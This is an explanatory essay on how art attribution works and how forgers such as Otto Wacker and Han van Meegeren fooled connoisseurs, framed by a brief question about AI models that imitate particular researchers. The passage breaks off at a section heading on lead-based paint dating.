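# Forgeries that fooled experts on style, and what they imply for AI imitations of researchers

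## How works are attributed, and what counts as evidence

An attribution is a claim that a particular person made a particular work. Many paintings, poems, letters and scores have no reliable signature, so scholars have to argue about who made them. They usually start from resemblance, such as a picture that looks like a Vermeer or a sonata that sounds like Haydn. A style match is a resemblance between the visible, verbal or musical features of a work and those of its supposed maker's known works. Forgers try to produce style matches, and some have deceived the leading specialists of their time, as the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren did with his fake Vermeers. Their success raises the question of what a style match shows about who made a work.

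The same question arises for an emulated researcher, an AI model trained or prompted to produce what a particular human researcher would. Such a model might write just like that person and still differ in research judgment, meaning how it decides which problems matter, which approach to try and which results to believe.

### Judging by eye

Connoisseurship means judging who made a work by looking at, reading or hearing it, using long familiarity with the maker's other works. It became a recognised skill in seventeenth-century Europe, when collectors were competing for old pictures and the market was filling with copies and fakes. Imitators troubled the landscape painter Claude Lorrain so much that he kept a record of his own paintings. Most artists left no such record, so a connoisseur compares a new candidate with a reference set, the works that specialists already accept as genuine.

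Giovanni Morelli (1816–91), an Italian who had trained as a doctor, thought that people were comparing the wrong parts of paintings. A painter plans the composition and a copyist studies it, so Morelli looked at ears, fingernails and the base of the thumb instead. Spector's *The Method of Morelli and Its Relation to Freudian Psychoanalysis* describes how he compared an ear by Leonardo da Vinci with one by Lorenzo di Credi, a painter of the same Florentine school, and used the difference in shape to tell the two painters apart. Morelli held that almost every painter has peculiarities, like a speaker's pet phrases, "which escape him without his being aware of it". A copyist who is concentrating on the face will not bother to get the ear right. Morelli's English editor compared the method to the way a handwriting expert studies the shapes of single letters.

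Morelli, writing under the Russian pseudonym Lermolieff, argued in *Kunstkritische Studien über italienische Malerei* (1890) that every independent master has a characteristic basic form for the hand and the ear, and that these forms are therefore decisive for attribution. He put flourishes down to acquired habit and considered them useful at most for recognising painters with no character of their own. He printed drawings of hands from eight painters' work and ears from eight painters' work for readers to study.

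Morelli reattributed 46 pictures in one Dresden gallery alone, according to History Today's *The Birth of Giovanni Morelli*. But Uglow (2011), in *The “New” Giorgione*, found that he seldom offered the comparisons of ears and other anatomical details for which he is famous when he assigned pictures to the Venetian painter Giorgione. Morelli wrote of one painting that a boy's head was so thoroughly like Giorgione that he needed no further proof. His most celebrated discovery was that Giorgione painted the *Sleeping Venus* in Dresden, which the gallery had listed under another painter's name. In 1880 he supported this attribution with a footnote on characteristic details. By 1891 he had cut the footnote and kept the documentary argument that a sixteenth-century Venetian, Marcantonio Michiel, had recorded a nude Venus asleep in a landscape.

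Wilhelm Bode of the Berlin museums thought Morelli's teaching would lead to ruinous dilettantism. Morelli replied in the 1890 preface that most of what Bode took for masterpieces looked to him like mediocre work by pupils. He said that both men were honestly reporting what they saw and that impartial judges would have to decide between them. He did not explain how the judges could decide, except by looking at the works again.

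Bode's assistant, Max J. Friedländer (1867–1958), became the leading authority on early Netherlandish painting and the best-known defender of the trained first impression. Suzanne Laemers, writing for the curators' network CODART (2015), explains that Friedländer looked at the whole picture rather than comparing forms and colours one at a time. He relied on what he called memory of forms, by which he meant re-experiencing the feeling an earlier picture had given him more than recalling its outlines. His impressions drew on months of travel every year to see originals. When he assembled an artist's works, he began with one or more paintings whose authorship was fairly certain, for example because an archive named the painter, and added others to that core as hypotheses. Even his intuitive attributions therefore often depended on documents.

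Critics objected that nobody can verify a feeling. Friedländer answered in 1919 that no one blames a physicist for failing to describe a superb sunrise, but that the student of art is concerned with precisely that splendour. This is a good defence of looking at pictures, but it doesn't justify attributions well, because who painted a picture is a matter of fact and a feeling about it can be wrong. Friedländer knew this, and claimed high probability but never proof. He expected mistakes and thought the courage to revise an opinion distinguished the true connoisseur. He also joked about the trade. Tauber (2024), in *„Wahrlich, ich sage Euch“*, quotes him as saying that laymen take the connoisseur for a magician, and that the connoisseur gets used to making a conjuror's gestures.

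He also warned against rejecting everything. Art History News' *What is a 'nein-sager'?* (2012) reprints a passage in which he divides critics into "Yes" men and "No" men. He writes that the "Yes" men have done more harm but have also been more useful, and that a "No" man who has never made a good positive attribution deserves no confidence. A critic who rejects every candidate avoids being fooled by forgeries but also misses genuine works, such as a lost Giorgione.

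### Style, materials and documents

There are three kinds of evidence about who made a work: its style, its physical materials, and related documents.

Style can rule out a claim about a work when it clashes with other works of known date. The Kröller-Müller Museum in the Netherlands owns a forged seascape that its founder bought in 1928 as a Van Gogh. Van Gogh supposedly painted it in the first week of June 1888, on his only visit to the Mediterranean. Bailey (2026), in *A Dutch museum has just put its fake Van Gogh on show*, quotes the museum's curator, Renske Cohen Tervaert, who says that neither the colour nor the short brushstrokes match the other pictures from that visit. If anything, they are slightly closer to his work of a year later. This is a strong reason to doubt the date, but on its own it doesn't rule out that Van Gogh painted the sea from memory in 1889. A matching style rules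 out even less, because anyone who has studied the pictures closely may be able to produce it.

Materials can rule out an attribution, however beautiful the picture is. An anachronism is a material, word, fact or practice that did not exist at the work's supposed date. A pigment that nobody manufactured before 1920 excludes a painter who died in 1890, unless a restorer added it later. Materials can also show that experts were wrong about a genuine work. Specialists long doubted a letter's claim that Van Gogh had repainted *Poplars near Nuenen* in Paris, well over a year after he first made it. The Art Newspaper (2026) reports that conservators have since confirmed the claim by finding cerulean blue, cadmium yellow and other pigments in the painting that he used in Paris and hardly or never in Nuenen. But materials that fit the supposed date and place seldom identify the maker. Bailey mentions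 grains of sand in the paint of a genuine Van Gogh seascape, which confirm that someone painted it on the beach but could not identify the painter.

Documents include letters, contracts, inventories, sales books and, above all, provenance, the record of who has owned a work and where it has been since it was made. They can rule out a claimed history. If a dealer says the artist's family sold a picture, but the family's books contain no such sale, the story is false. The picture might still be genuine, since people who steal or smuggle real paintings also lie about them, but the buyer has one less reason to believe it is.

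Evidence is useful for catching a forger if it is an independent check, meaning a test whose result does not depend on the features the forger tried to match. General style almost never qualifies, because the forger was trying to match it. Morelli's comparison of ears is best understood as an attempt to find an independent check within style, among details too dull for an imitator to notice. But he published those details with illustrations, so forgers could learn them too. Pigments and paperwork likewise work as independent checks only as long as the forger has not thought of them or cannot get them right.

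### Copies and new works

Reece (2018), in *Composing Authority in Six Forged “Haydn” Sonatas*, summarises the philosopher Jerrold Levinson's distinction between two kinds of forgery. An inventive forgery is a new work falsely attributed to an existing author, while a referential forgery is a copy of an authentic work that someone passes off as the original. Reece adds that inventive forgeries are fairly common in music, but a referential one is difficult and perhaps impossible to imagine.

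An expert who finds the original behind a copy can compare the two directly. An inventive forgery has no original, so the expert can only compare it with the whole reference set and ask whether the supposed artist would have made it, which is a judgment about a person as much as about an object. The forger can also choose a subject and period from which few genuine works survive for comparison.

### Otto Wacker's Van Goghs

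A scandal in 1920s Berlin brought all these kinds of evidence before a court. Around 1925, Otto Wacker, a dancer from Düsseldorf turned art dealer, began selling previously unknown paintings as Van Goghs. In *Van Gogh fakes*, Feilchenfeldt counts 33 of them, all forgeries. Feilchenfeldt's father, who had the same name, was one of the two dealers who exposed Wacker.

The paintings had certificates from Jacob-Baart de la Faille, who was preparing the standard catalogue of Van Gogh's work, and from the critics Julius Meier-Graefe and Hans Rosenhagen, but their provenance was very poor. Wacker said that a Russian from the imperial dynasty had bought thirty Van Goghs early on and smuggled them to Switzerland, and that he could not name the man because relatives in the Soviet Union might suffer. Dealers often conceal their suppliers, and German collectors badly wanted late Van Goghs, so established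 galleries bought the paintings.

Wacker's brother Leonhard, a painter and restorer, probably made most of the pictures. Koldehoff, in *The Wacker forgeries* (2002), traces thirty of them to genuine Van Goghs that the forger copied in whole or in part, and doubts that the remaining three ever passed through Wacker's hands. After Wacker took a genuine painting of olive trees on commission, he soon offered further versions of it. The forger also copied a painting of a plate of potatoes but mistook them for bread rolls. The pictures are therefore imperfect examples of inventive forgery. Wacker sold them as additional versions rather than as the originals, and additional versions were no cause for alarm because Van Gogh did paint many subjects more than once.

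The exposure of Wacker's Van Goghs began in January 1928, when the Berlin firm of Paul Cassirer was about to open a Van Gogh exhibition. The pictures were already on the walls except for four that Wacker had promised, which arrived late and stood on the floor beneath the spaces left for them. Grete Ring, one of the firm's partners, was walking round the room and stopped as soon as she saw them. She called for the elder Feilchenfeldt, and they agreed that all four were fakes. This is a strong example of a trained first impression detecting forgeries, although it helped that the room was full of other Van Goghs. But experts with at least as much experience had looked at Wacker's pictures and certified them as genuine. To explain this, Ring later suggested that a forgery can set off associations that an expert has formed from close knowledge of the real works, so that under some conditions the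 knowledge itself misleads.

At the trial in April 1932, the experts disagreed. De la Faille, who had catalogued the paintings as genuine in 1928 and put them in a book of false Van Goghs in 1930, told the court that five were genuine after all. He said one of the five, a picture of haystacks, exactly matched a description in one of Van Gogh's letters. The match was not independent evidence, because the letters were in print and Koldehoff lists both of Wacker's haystack pictures as copies of a real Van Gogh, so a letter describing the original would fit the copies too. Hendrik Bremmer, adviser to the founder of the Kröller-Müller, said that only inner perception could separate true from false, and judged eight of sixteen pictures genuine and eight false. Rosenhagen found the works inferior but genuine. Meier-Graefe had decided that they were all fakes, and said that collectors who relied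 on expert opinions had themselves to blame. Ludwig Justi, director of the National Gallery in Berlin, called every one a forgery beyond any doubt.

Some of these witnesses had interests to protect besides their reputations. Bremmer had recommended the seascape that Helene Kröller-Müller bought, and Koldehoff notes that de la Faille had a financial interest in one of the five paintings he defended.

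The technical evidence was better, with one exception. The Dutch painter A. M. de Wild had found traces of resin in Wacker's pictures that Van Gogh's paint did not contain. Hellmuth Ruhemann, a Berlin conservator, testified that his colour and cleaning tests had shown eleven of sixteen works to be forgeries, with deliberately added dirt and dents. The restorer Kurt Wehlte showed X-rays of one of Wacker's pictures beside X-rays of a supposedly genuine Van Gogh, a *Wheatfield with Reaper* from the National Gallery, and the difference in technique was plain. But the National Gallery picture may also have been a forgery. Its history led back to the Paris art trade and not to Van Gogh's family, and the 1970 edition of de la Faille's catalogue classed it as a forgery. If so, as Feilchenfeldt remarks, the X-rays proved only that the two pictures were by different forgers.

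Feilchenfeldt thinks the most important testimony came from Vincent Willem van Gogh, the painter's nephew, who knew the family's sales records. They contained no large sale to any Russian, and only the dealer Paul Cassirer had bought on anything like that scale. The nephew had told de la Faille much the same in a letter of March 1928, four years before the trial. The court found Wacker guilty of fraud and falsifying documents, and after an appeal he received nineteen months in prison and a fine of 30,000 marks.

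At least one of his pictures stayed in the reference set after the conviction. The editors of the 1970 catalogue accepted *The Plain at Auvers* as a Van Gogh, and Koldehoff records that the scholar Jan Hulsker accepted it again in 1996.

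## How Han van Meegeren's false Vermeers were made and accepted

Han van Meegeren (1889–1947), a Dutch portrait painter, invented new compositions for his false Vermeers, whereas Wacker's forger mostly reworked existing Van Goghs. Van Meegeren painted religious scenes of a kind that historians suspected Johannes Vermeer (1632–75) had made, though hardly any were known. Between 1937 and 1943, buyers took six of these forgeries for real Vermeers.

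Van Meegeren later told a court that critics had ignored him and that he had wanted to prove his worth by painting a perfect seventeenth-century canvas. The website Essential Vermeer prefers the account of his biographer Jonathan Lopez, who describes him as a professional crook who spent almost his whole adult life selling fake Old Masters through front men. If Lopez is right, van Meegeren knew from long practice how buyers tested a picture.

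### Making new paint look old

Oil paint takes about fifty years to harden fully, and until then alcohol tends to dissolve it, so a dealer could expose a recent fake with a little alcohol. In The New York Review of Books, a review of Lopez's biography of van Meegeren describes a group of fake Dutch masters from the 1920s that passed this test because their maker used gelatine instead of oil. But a drop of water sank straight into the paint and raised a blob, which doesn't happen on an old oil painting. Lopez believes that van Meegeren painted several of these fakes. The reviewer finds the circumstantial evidence rather convincing but keeps an open mind.

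In the 1930s, van Meegeren spent years in the south of France developing a better binder. He settled on phenol-formaldehyde, the synthetic resin known as Bakelite, which hardens when heated. He used it in *The Supper at Emmaus* (1936–37), which shows the risen Christ blessing bread before two disciples who have not yet recognised him.

Van Meegeren started with a genuine seventeenth-century painting and rubbed away most of the image with pumice and water, taking care to preserve the old network of cracks, which he needed for the new picture. The University of Bristol's *The Hans Van Meegeren Forgeries* adds that the canvas still had its original stretcher, and that he cut it down and kept a piece of what he removed. The back of the painting therefore showed old wood and old cloth.

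Van Meegeren painted Christ's robe with natural ultramarine, a blue ground from lapis lazuli, because Vermeer had used it and he feared that a modern synthetic blue would expose the forgery. Natural ultramarine cost more than gold by weight. Bailey (2010), in *The source of infamous forger Van Meegeren’s secret supplies exposed*, reports from a Scotland Yard file that the London firm Winsor & Newton normally sold one or two ounces a year, but took orders for almost twelve between February and May 1931. Van Meegeren admitted to buying four ounces, but the police thought he might have bought all of it.

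Van Meegeren ground his pigments in oil of lilacs, mixed them with the resin dissolved in benzene or turpentine, and baked the painting for several hours at more than 100 °C, after which alcohol no longer affected the paint. To make the painting look even older, he rolled the canvas around a cylinder in several directions, which opened large cracks, and filled them with ink to imitate dirt. Richardson (1950), in *The Van Meegeren affair*, calls the ink a notorious faker's trick.

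These steps dealt with the checks a buyer in 1937 was likely to make. The paint was still new, and chemists found the resin after the war. But Keazor (2014), in *Das System Han van Meegerens*, points out that nobody at the time looked for Bakelite, because nobody expected it even in a forgery. Van Meegeren was also less careful than people long believed. CODART's *New facts on forged Vermeer painting* reports that the museum's recent analysis found pigments that did not exist before the nineteenth century.

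The resin also made the paint much less manageable than ordinary oil paint, which stays soft long enough for a painter to blend one tone into the next. Lopez thinks that van Meegeren fell back on the precise draughtsmanship he had learned as an architecture student. The difficulty of blending would have mattered most in an imitation of Vermeer's interiors, with their soft transitions of light.

### The Vermeer that scholars expected

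Van Meegeren first tried an interior. *Gentleman and Lady at the Spinet*, from about 1932, has a man standing much like the one in Vermeer's *Music Lesson*, and a tapestry and a framed landscape taken from other Vermeers. It also borrows from the *Allegory of Faith*, a late Vermeer that the art historian Abraham Bredius had discovered. Lopez takes this as a sign that van Meegeren had learned to aim at the tastes of particular authorities. Bredius certified the picture and praised it as a masterpiece. Even so, it drew unfavourable comments as soon as it came on the market, and other galleries turned it down before the Goupil Gallery in Paris bought it and sold it to a banker.

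Anyone who doubted an interior could compare it with real ones in museums, but there were far fewer pictures to compare with an early religious work. *Christ in the House of Martha and Mary* in Edinburgh and *Diana and Her Companions* in The Hague, both from about 1654–56, look little like the quiet domestic scenes that made Vermeer famous. Keazor explains that the two pictures left historians wondering whether the Edinburgh painting was a one-off or part of an undiscovered group of religious works, and whether Vermeer had been to Italy. Richardson recalls that Vermeer scholars of the 1930s were convinced he had painted a series for the meeting place of a secret religious society. Later they theorised that he had travelled to Italy and been influenced by Caravaggio, the painter of dramatically lit biblical scenes who died in 1610.

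*The Supper at Emmaus* suited both theories. Van Meegeren based the composition on Caravaggio's painting of the same subject in Milan. He added features from Vermeer's mature work, such as harmonies of blue and yellow, a white jug, and small dots of light on the bread. Historians could place the painting between Vermeer's early history paintings and his later interiors, a period from which they had almost no work by him.

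A painting's agreement with a theory can be good evidence for its attribution if the person who turned it up had never heard of the theory. But Vermeer scholars discussed the Italian hypothesis openly, so a Vermeer based on Caravaggio was not an independent check. A forger could paint to fit the hypothesis, just as he could copy a jug.

The theory that Vermeer had studied in Italy helped admirers to accept the picture, and they then used the picture to support the theory. Time's *From a Linen Closet* (1938) said that Vermeer could only have seen the Caravaggio in Rome as a young man, and that the picture's resemblance to it was strong evidence that he had studied in Italy.

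The New York Review of Books argues that the experts should have known better, because they already knew an example of Vermeer's religious art. The *Allegory of Faith* is a plainly Catholic painting in a baroque style, quite unlike van Meegeren's gaunt, still figures. Bredius had owned it, and it had once been on loan to the museum that bought the *Emmaus*. The criticism is fair, but a believer could answer that the *Allegory* is a late work, that the *Emmaus* was supposed to be an early one, and that the genuine early pictures don't look much like the late ones either. There were so few early works that it was hard to say what an early Vermeer could not look like.

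### Bredius and the Boijmans museum

Bredius was in his eighties and living in Monaco when he saw the *Emmaus* in September 1937. He had directed the Mauritshuis, the picture gallery in The Hague, from 1889 to 1909, and colleagues called him "the Pope". Maatschappij der Nederlandse Letterkunde's *Abraham Bredius* (1947) notes that he had no academic training and held only honorary doctorates. Much of his reputation came from his work with documents. He was the first to get access to the Dutch notarial archives for art history, and he used them to identify painters known only by a name or initials.

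Van Meegeren told a friend, the lawyer C. A. Boon, that the painting was a genuine Vermeer, and asked him to show it to Bredius. Boon, who seems to have believed him, presented himself to Bredius as trustee of a Dutch family's estate. According to Essential Vermeer, Bredius had some doubts at first, but they had gone by the time he wrote his article for *The Burlington Magazine*, the leading English art-historical journal, which published it in November.

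In the article, Bredius writes that it is a wonderful moment when a lover of art suddenly meets an unknown painting by a great master. He says he needed neither the signature nor the dots of light on the bread to convince him it was a Vermeer. He is inclined to call it *the* masterpiece of Vermeer, and describes it as "quite different from all his other paintings and yet every inch a Vermeer". He dates it to about the same time as the Edinburgh painting, or perhaps a little later.

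It is hard to think of a feature that could have counted against the picture on those terms. Bredius took its resemblances to other Vermeers as confirming the attribution, and its differences as making the discovery more exciting. He was moved most by its depth of religious feeling, even though he wrote that no other picture by Vermeer had such sentiment.

The provenance could not make up for this. Van Meegeren's own story, according to Richardson, involved a castle in Holland, a family that had emigrated to the south of France with its pictures, and a woman called Mavroeke who was supposedly in love with him. The Press Association's April 1938 report, *Dutch Old Master*, describes a Dutch family of modest means in Paris who found the unframed canvas in a linen cupboard after owning it for 260 years, which would mean they had acquired it within about three years of Vermeer's death. Keazor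 (2013), in *Mieux que l'original*, mentions an old Italian collection instead. None of these versions named an owner whose papers a buyer could check. When recently asked for the painting's full provenance, Museum Boijmans Van Beuningen replied on its page for *The Supper at Emmaus* that its records mention only the dealer, D. A. Hoogendijk.

Several leading Dutch art historians soon accepted the attribution. Essential Vermeer attributes their apparent consensus largely to respect for Bredius. To the extent that they were following him, their five endorsements added little evidence to his. Richardson says no expert objected in print because Bredius's reputation was unimpeachable, the picture was very good as fakes go, and it confirmed pet theories.

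Dirk Hannema, director of the Boijmans museum in Rotterdam, bought the painting for 520,000 guilders, ahead of the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam. The money came from the Rembrandt Society, which helps Dutch museums buy art, from the shipowner Willem van der Vorm and other private collectors, and from Bredius himself. According to a 1946 article in the Flemish review Dietsche Warande en Belfort, the purchase had seemed urgent because someone had already offered the picture for sale in London and it might go to Germany. The writer considers this urgency one of several good excuses for the buyers.

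In 1938 the museum showed the *Emmaus* among 450 Dutch masterpieces. One German critic found the area around it as quiet as a chapel. Time reports that visitors complained about the noise of the parquet floor, so the museum put down carpets. According to Essential Vermeer, the picture moved many critics so strongly that they didn't question it. Their feelings were no doubt sincere, but they were weak evidence that Vermeer painted it, because a modern painter can move people too.

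### From the *Emmaus* to Göring

The accepted list of Vermeers was unreliable before van Meegeren added to it. The French critic Théophile Thoré, who revived Vermeer's reputation in the 1860s, listed more than 70 works, including some he himself considered doubtful. Scholars now accept about half that number. In 1935 Hannema exhibited fifteen paintings in Rotterdam as Vermeers, and at least six of them were by other artists. The art historian A. B. de Vries counted 43 Vermeers in his 1939 book and 35 in the 1948 edition, after the van Meegeren affair had, as he put it, opened his eyes.

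Some of the paintings wrongly attributed to Vermeer were recent forgeries. In 1927 Wilhelm Bode, the Berlin museum director, certified a *Lacemaker* as a Vermeer, and the American collector Andrew Mellon later bought it. Lopez attributes the painting to van Meegeren. If he is right, experts in the 1930s were already judging newly discovered "Vermeers" partly against van Meegeren's earlier forgeries.

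This happened on a much larger scale after the *Emmaus*. Essential Vermeer lists the following sales, with a price range where accounts differ. The two interiors imitate Pieter de Hooch, a contemporary of Vermeer.

| Painting | Made | Buyer | Price in guilders |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Supper at Emmaus* | 1936–37 | Museum Boijmans | 520,000–550,000 |
| *Interior with Drinkers* ("De Hooch") | 1937–38 | D. G. van Beuningen | 219,000–220,000 |
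| *Interior with Cardplayers* ("De Hooch") | 1938–39 | Willem van der Vorm | 219,000–220,000 |
| *Head of Christ* | 1940–41 | D. G. van Beuningen | 400,000–475,000 |
| *The Last Supper* | 1940–42 | D. G. van Beuningen | 1,600,000 |
| *The Blessing of Jacob* | 1941–42 | Willem van der Vorm | 1,270,000 |
| *Christ with the Adulteress* | 1941–42 | Hermann Göring | 1,650,000 |
| *The Washing of the Feet* | 1941–43 | Dutch state, for the Rijksmuseum | 1,250,000–1,300,000 |

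The *Head of Christ* is an example of how one forgery helped sell the next. Rens Strijbs, an acquaintance of van Meegeren's who knew little about art, took it to Hoogendijk's gallery in Amsterdam and said it came from an "old family". Hoogendijk had never heard of Strijbs but had no doubt about the picture. Hannema and David Roell of the Rijksmuseum thought it was a study for the *Emmaus*. Then a *Last Supper* appeared, and the *Head* could pass as a study for that as well. The shipping magnate van Beuningen, who had bought the *Head*, was eager to have the big painting too, and returned the *Head* as part of the payment.

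Van Meegeren could not hire models for the thirteen figures in *The Last Supper*, because models might talk. He worked mostly from imagination and based the head of Saint John on Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring*. Over the next two years he took less and less trouble. He reused the white jug from the *Emmaus*. He used modern cobalt blue in the picture that went to Göring, because he could no longer get natural ultramarine from London. He later said he had not tried harder with *The Blessing of Jacob* because "they sold just the same".

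Keazor's explanation is that buyers now compared a new religious Vermeer with the *Emmaus* and the pictures that had followed it, instead of with Vermeer's own paintings. The new picture was bound to match because the same man had painted them all. Edward Dolnick, another biographer of van Meegeren, adds that every new fake widened the idea of what a Vermeer could look like, which made the next one easier to paint. The philosopher Nelson Goodman later based an argument about forgery on this kind of corrupted comparison.

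Time wrote in 1938 that there were three religious paintings under Vermeer's name, including the *Emmaus*. Van Meegeren had sold five more by 1943, so six of the eight were his. The New York Review of Books points out that the attribution of all five depended on the *Emmaus* being genuine, although they looked like further discoveries that supported it.

Van Meegeren sold *Christ with the Adulteress* through an agent to Alois Miedl, a German banker and art dealer, who sold it to Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force. Göring paid with 137 pictures from his largely looted collection, according to a New Yorker review on the blog The Forger Strikes Back, or 200, according to Essential Vermeer. Van Meegeren later presented the deal as a trick on the Nazis, but Keazor says van Meegeren had not foreseen where the painting would end up.

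### Those who doubted

Some people did see that the later pictures were bad. The Rijksmuseum had just acquired *The Washing of the Feet* for about 1.3 million guilders when Willy Auping, a curator at the Kröller-Müller Museum, wrote in his diary that everything in it was "just bad and crude". He thought it absurd to believe that Vermeer could have painted it. Auping judged by eye, as Bredius had, and he was right. He seems to have asked whether the picture was good enough to be by Vermeer, while the buyers asked whether it belonged with the other religious pictures attributed to Vermeer.

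His judgment had no effect on the sales, because he recorded it in a diary that only became known decades later. It also concerns one of the weakest fakes, so we can't infer from it what he would have thought of the *Emmaus* in 1937. The galleries that turned down the *Spinet* did so because they doubted it, despite a certificate from Bredius, but dealers don't usually publish their reasons for declining a picture.

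The art historian M. M. van Dantzig wrote in 1947 that he had recognised the *Emmaus* as a forgery in 1939 and that the war had prevented him from publishing a book about it. He supported his case with a montage that matched details of the painting first to genuine Vermeers and then to van Meegeren's signed work. Keazor finds the comparisons illuminating, but notes that they mostly became possible only after van Meegeren had confessed, and that only then did they win general acceptance. Until the confession, no one had a reason to single out his work for comparison.

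Other critics became very confident after the confession. Richardson wrote in 1950 that nobody could have painted these "androgynous Christ figures" before 1860, and he called the later fakes blatant horrors. He admitted, though, that it is easy to be wise after the event. Keazor suspects that some of the contempt came from embarrassment.

### What secrecy, rivalry and the war added

The war cannot explain the first success, because Bredius accepted the *Emmaus* in peacetime and the museum displayed it a year before the fighting began. But Rotterdam was already competing with Amsterdam for the picture, and both had reason to fear losing it to a foreign buyer.

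That fear grew much stronger after the Germans occupied the Netherlands in May 1940. Keazor describes a wish to keep newly found national masterpieces from leaving the country or being destroyed in the fighting, and thinks the pressure to decide quickly was a major reason people bought such weak pictures. Van Beuningen and van der Vorm were also rival collectors, and CODART reports that such men sold parts of their collections to pay for the new Vermeers. A collector who stopped to investigate could lose the picture to his rival or to Germany. On the German side, Heinrich Hoffmann, an adviser to Hitler on art, argued that a Vermeer as important as the *Adulteress* should go to Hitler instead of Göring.

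Secrecy probably helped in a simpler way, because an old family selling a treasure anonymously would not have seemed strange in an occupied country. Strijbs could mention only an "old family", while Otto Wacker had needed a story about a Russian nobleman with relatives in danger to explain his silence.

The war also removed the best way to check a new picture, which was to hang it beside a real Vermeer. Grete Ring had been able to make that kind of comparison with Wacker's Van Goghs in Berlin. But Dutch museums had put their treasures into storage, and the *Emmaus* ended up in limestone caves near Maastricht. Buyers in 1942 had to rely on photographs and on their memory of paintings, including the *Emmaus*, which was also a van Meegeren forgery.

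Lopez also argues that the late fakes presented Vermeer in the light of Nazi-inspired art, which looked plausible to people who saw such imagery every day. The fakes do closely resemble the religious pictures that van Meegeren had painted under his own name in the 1920s. Lopez's explanation may help account for the sales after 1940, but it is less helpful for the *Emmaus*, which also impressed an English journal and an American magazine.

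The New York Review of Books finds it striking that the deception was exposed within weeks of the war's end. Allied investigators found Göring's picture and traced it back through Miedl, and the Dutch authorities arrested van Meegeren in May 1945 for selling a national treasure to the enemy. He escaped that charge by confessing that he had painted the picture. The return of the real Vermeers had little to do with the exposure.

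## How the false Vermeers were proved to be modern

The first evidence against the false Vermeers was the forger's confession. On 12 July 1945, about six weeks after his arrest, Han van Meegeren announced from his cell that he had painted Göring's picture, *Christ with the Adulteress*. According to *The Van Meegeren Art Forgeries*, a Florida State University mathematics handout, he also claimed to have painted the *Emmaus*, four other accepted Vermeers and the two De Hooghs. No laboratory finding had yet cast doubt on any of these paintings.

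Van Meegeren's confession is weak evidence on its own, because it gave him a defence against the charge of collaboration. But he only needed to have painted Göring's picture to escape that charge. Claiming the *Emmaus* as well made his story harder to believe, since many people were sure that a third-rate painter could not have produced it. Grøn adds in *Den falske Vermeer*, a Danish teaching text, that people who had invested huge sums in the pictures were especially reluctant to believe him. His story had some support from his studio in Nice, which held four more pictures in the manner of Dutch masters, two of them in Vermeer's. All four were unsigned and apparently never offered for sale.

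The authorities then had van Meegeren paint a new "Vermeer", *Jesus Among the Doctors*. According to Essential Vermeer, he worked under police guard with the same materials and techniques as before. He had almost finished when he learned that the charge against him had been changed from collaboration to forgery. According to Florida State University, he refused to complete and age the picture because he hoped to keep his ageing method secret.

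By painting a new picture, Van Meegeren showed that he could work in this style, which people had doubted, but not that he had painted the *Emmaus*. The new picture was also poor enough for sceptics to use against him. According to MIFF's *Van Meegeren's Faked Vermeers*, a film festival's note on a documentary about the case, the result was inconclusive and the court turned to science.

### The Coremans commission

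The court appointed an international committee under Paul Coremans, a Belgian chemist. According to RKD Studies' *Forgeries of Vermeer paintings*, he did the technical work with Wiebo Froentjes, a chemist at the Dutch ministry of justice, and Martin de Wild, who had earlier found resin in Otto Wacker's false Van Goghs. They examined a dozen paintings and materials from van Meegeren's studio.

Resin was again the most important finding. The University of Bristol page on the case reports traces of phenol-formaldehyde in all the paints. Chemists first made this resin in the late nineteenth century, so Vermeer could not have used it. A restorer might leave a modern resin in a varnish or a retouched patch, but would have no reason to put it throughout the original paint. The resin alone is therefore nearly enough to show that the paintings are modern. It doesn't identify the painter, but Grøn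 writes that van Meegeren told the authorities something about how he artificially aged the paintings before he stopped cooperating. If he mentioned the resin, finding it also supported his confession.

In a genuine old painting, the pattern of cracks on the surface matches the pattern in the X-ray. The confiscated pictures had many more cracks on the surface than the X-rays showed, as one would expect if someone had painted over an old, cracked layer and then cracked the new paint separately. This mismatch alone shows only that the upper paint has a different history from whatever lies beneath it. Heavy repainting of a real seventeenth-century picture might produce a similar result.

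The investigators also compared X-rays of faces. In the X-ray of Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring*, the lit and shaded parts of the face contrast sharply. The Saint John in *The Last Supper*, whose head van Meegeren had based on that girl, shows little contrast. He had copied the visible face but had not built up the paint as Vermeer did. This check is independent because a forger working from the visible picture would not have been trying to match its X-ray. The result is evidence against Vermeer as the painter, but it doesn't date the picture, and a painting by a pupil of Vermeer's might have failed the check too.

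Other X-rays showed remains of earlier pictures under the forgeries. That is suspicious, but seventeenth-century painters also reused canvases. The chemists found stronger evidence in two of the paintings, which contained cobalt blue, a pigment nobody manufactured until the nineteenth century. If the cobalt blue belongs to the original paint, Vermeer could not have painted those two. The blue in the *Emmaus* was natural ultramarine, so an admirer of that painting could accept the cobalt result and give up only the worse pictures.

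The evidence that pointed most directly to van Meegeren was a piece he had kept from the old canvas of the *Emmaus*, which investigators found and matched to the painting. The offcut showed that he had handled the canvas, but it couldn't be used to date the paint, since the owner of a real Vermeer could also trim it and keep the piece. Because the resin showed that the paint was modern, it is very unlikely that anyone other than van Meegeren forged the painting.

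The trial opened on 29 October 1947. The court sentenced van Meegeren to a year in prison for forgery, and he died on 30 December before serving it.

### Decoen's objection

Some people who still believed the *Emmaus* was a Vermeer argued that the other forgeries, especially the one van Meegeren had painted under guard, were too much worse to be by the same man. The panel replied that he had been fiercely determined to prove himself with the *Emmaus*, and had taken less trouble once he saw how easily it sold. This is plausible, and van Meegeren said much the same about *The Blessing of Jacob*. But it is a claim about his motives, and anyone who saw the *Emmaus* as a Vermeer could still reject it.

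Jean Decoen, a Belgian art expert, made the best-known case for the doubters in his 1951 book *Retour à la vérité* ("Return to the Truth"). He argued that the *Emmaus* and *The Last Supper* were real Vermeers and that van Meegeren had used them as models for his own fakes. That would explain both the difference in quality and the forgeries' close resemblance to the *Emmaus*. D. G. van Beuningen, the owner of *The Last Supper*, sued Coremans in Brussels, alleging that he had wrongly called it a forgery and destroyed its value. Van Beuningen died in 1955, and his heirs carried on the case.

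Coremans replied with better evidence this time. He produced a photograph of a hunting scene attributed to the seventeenth-century painter Abraham Hondius, and evidence that van Meegeren had bought the painting in 1940. X-rays of *The Last Supper* showed the same scene. If the canvas still carried a hunting scene in 1940, Vermeer cannot have painted *The Last Supper* on top of it. The court found for Coremans.

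The hunting scene disproved half of Decoen's claim without any argument about quality, because it gave an earliest date for *The Last Supper* and connected the canvas to van Meegeren. The case against the *Emmaus* still rested on the resin, the cracks and the offcut. That case was already strong, but a test that dated the paint another way would make it harder to dispute.

### Dating the paint by its lead

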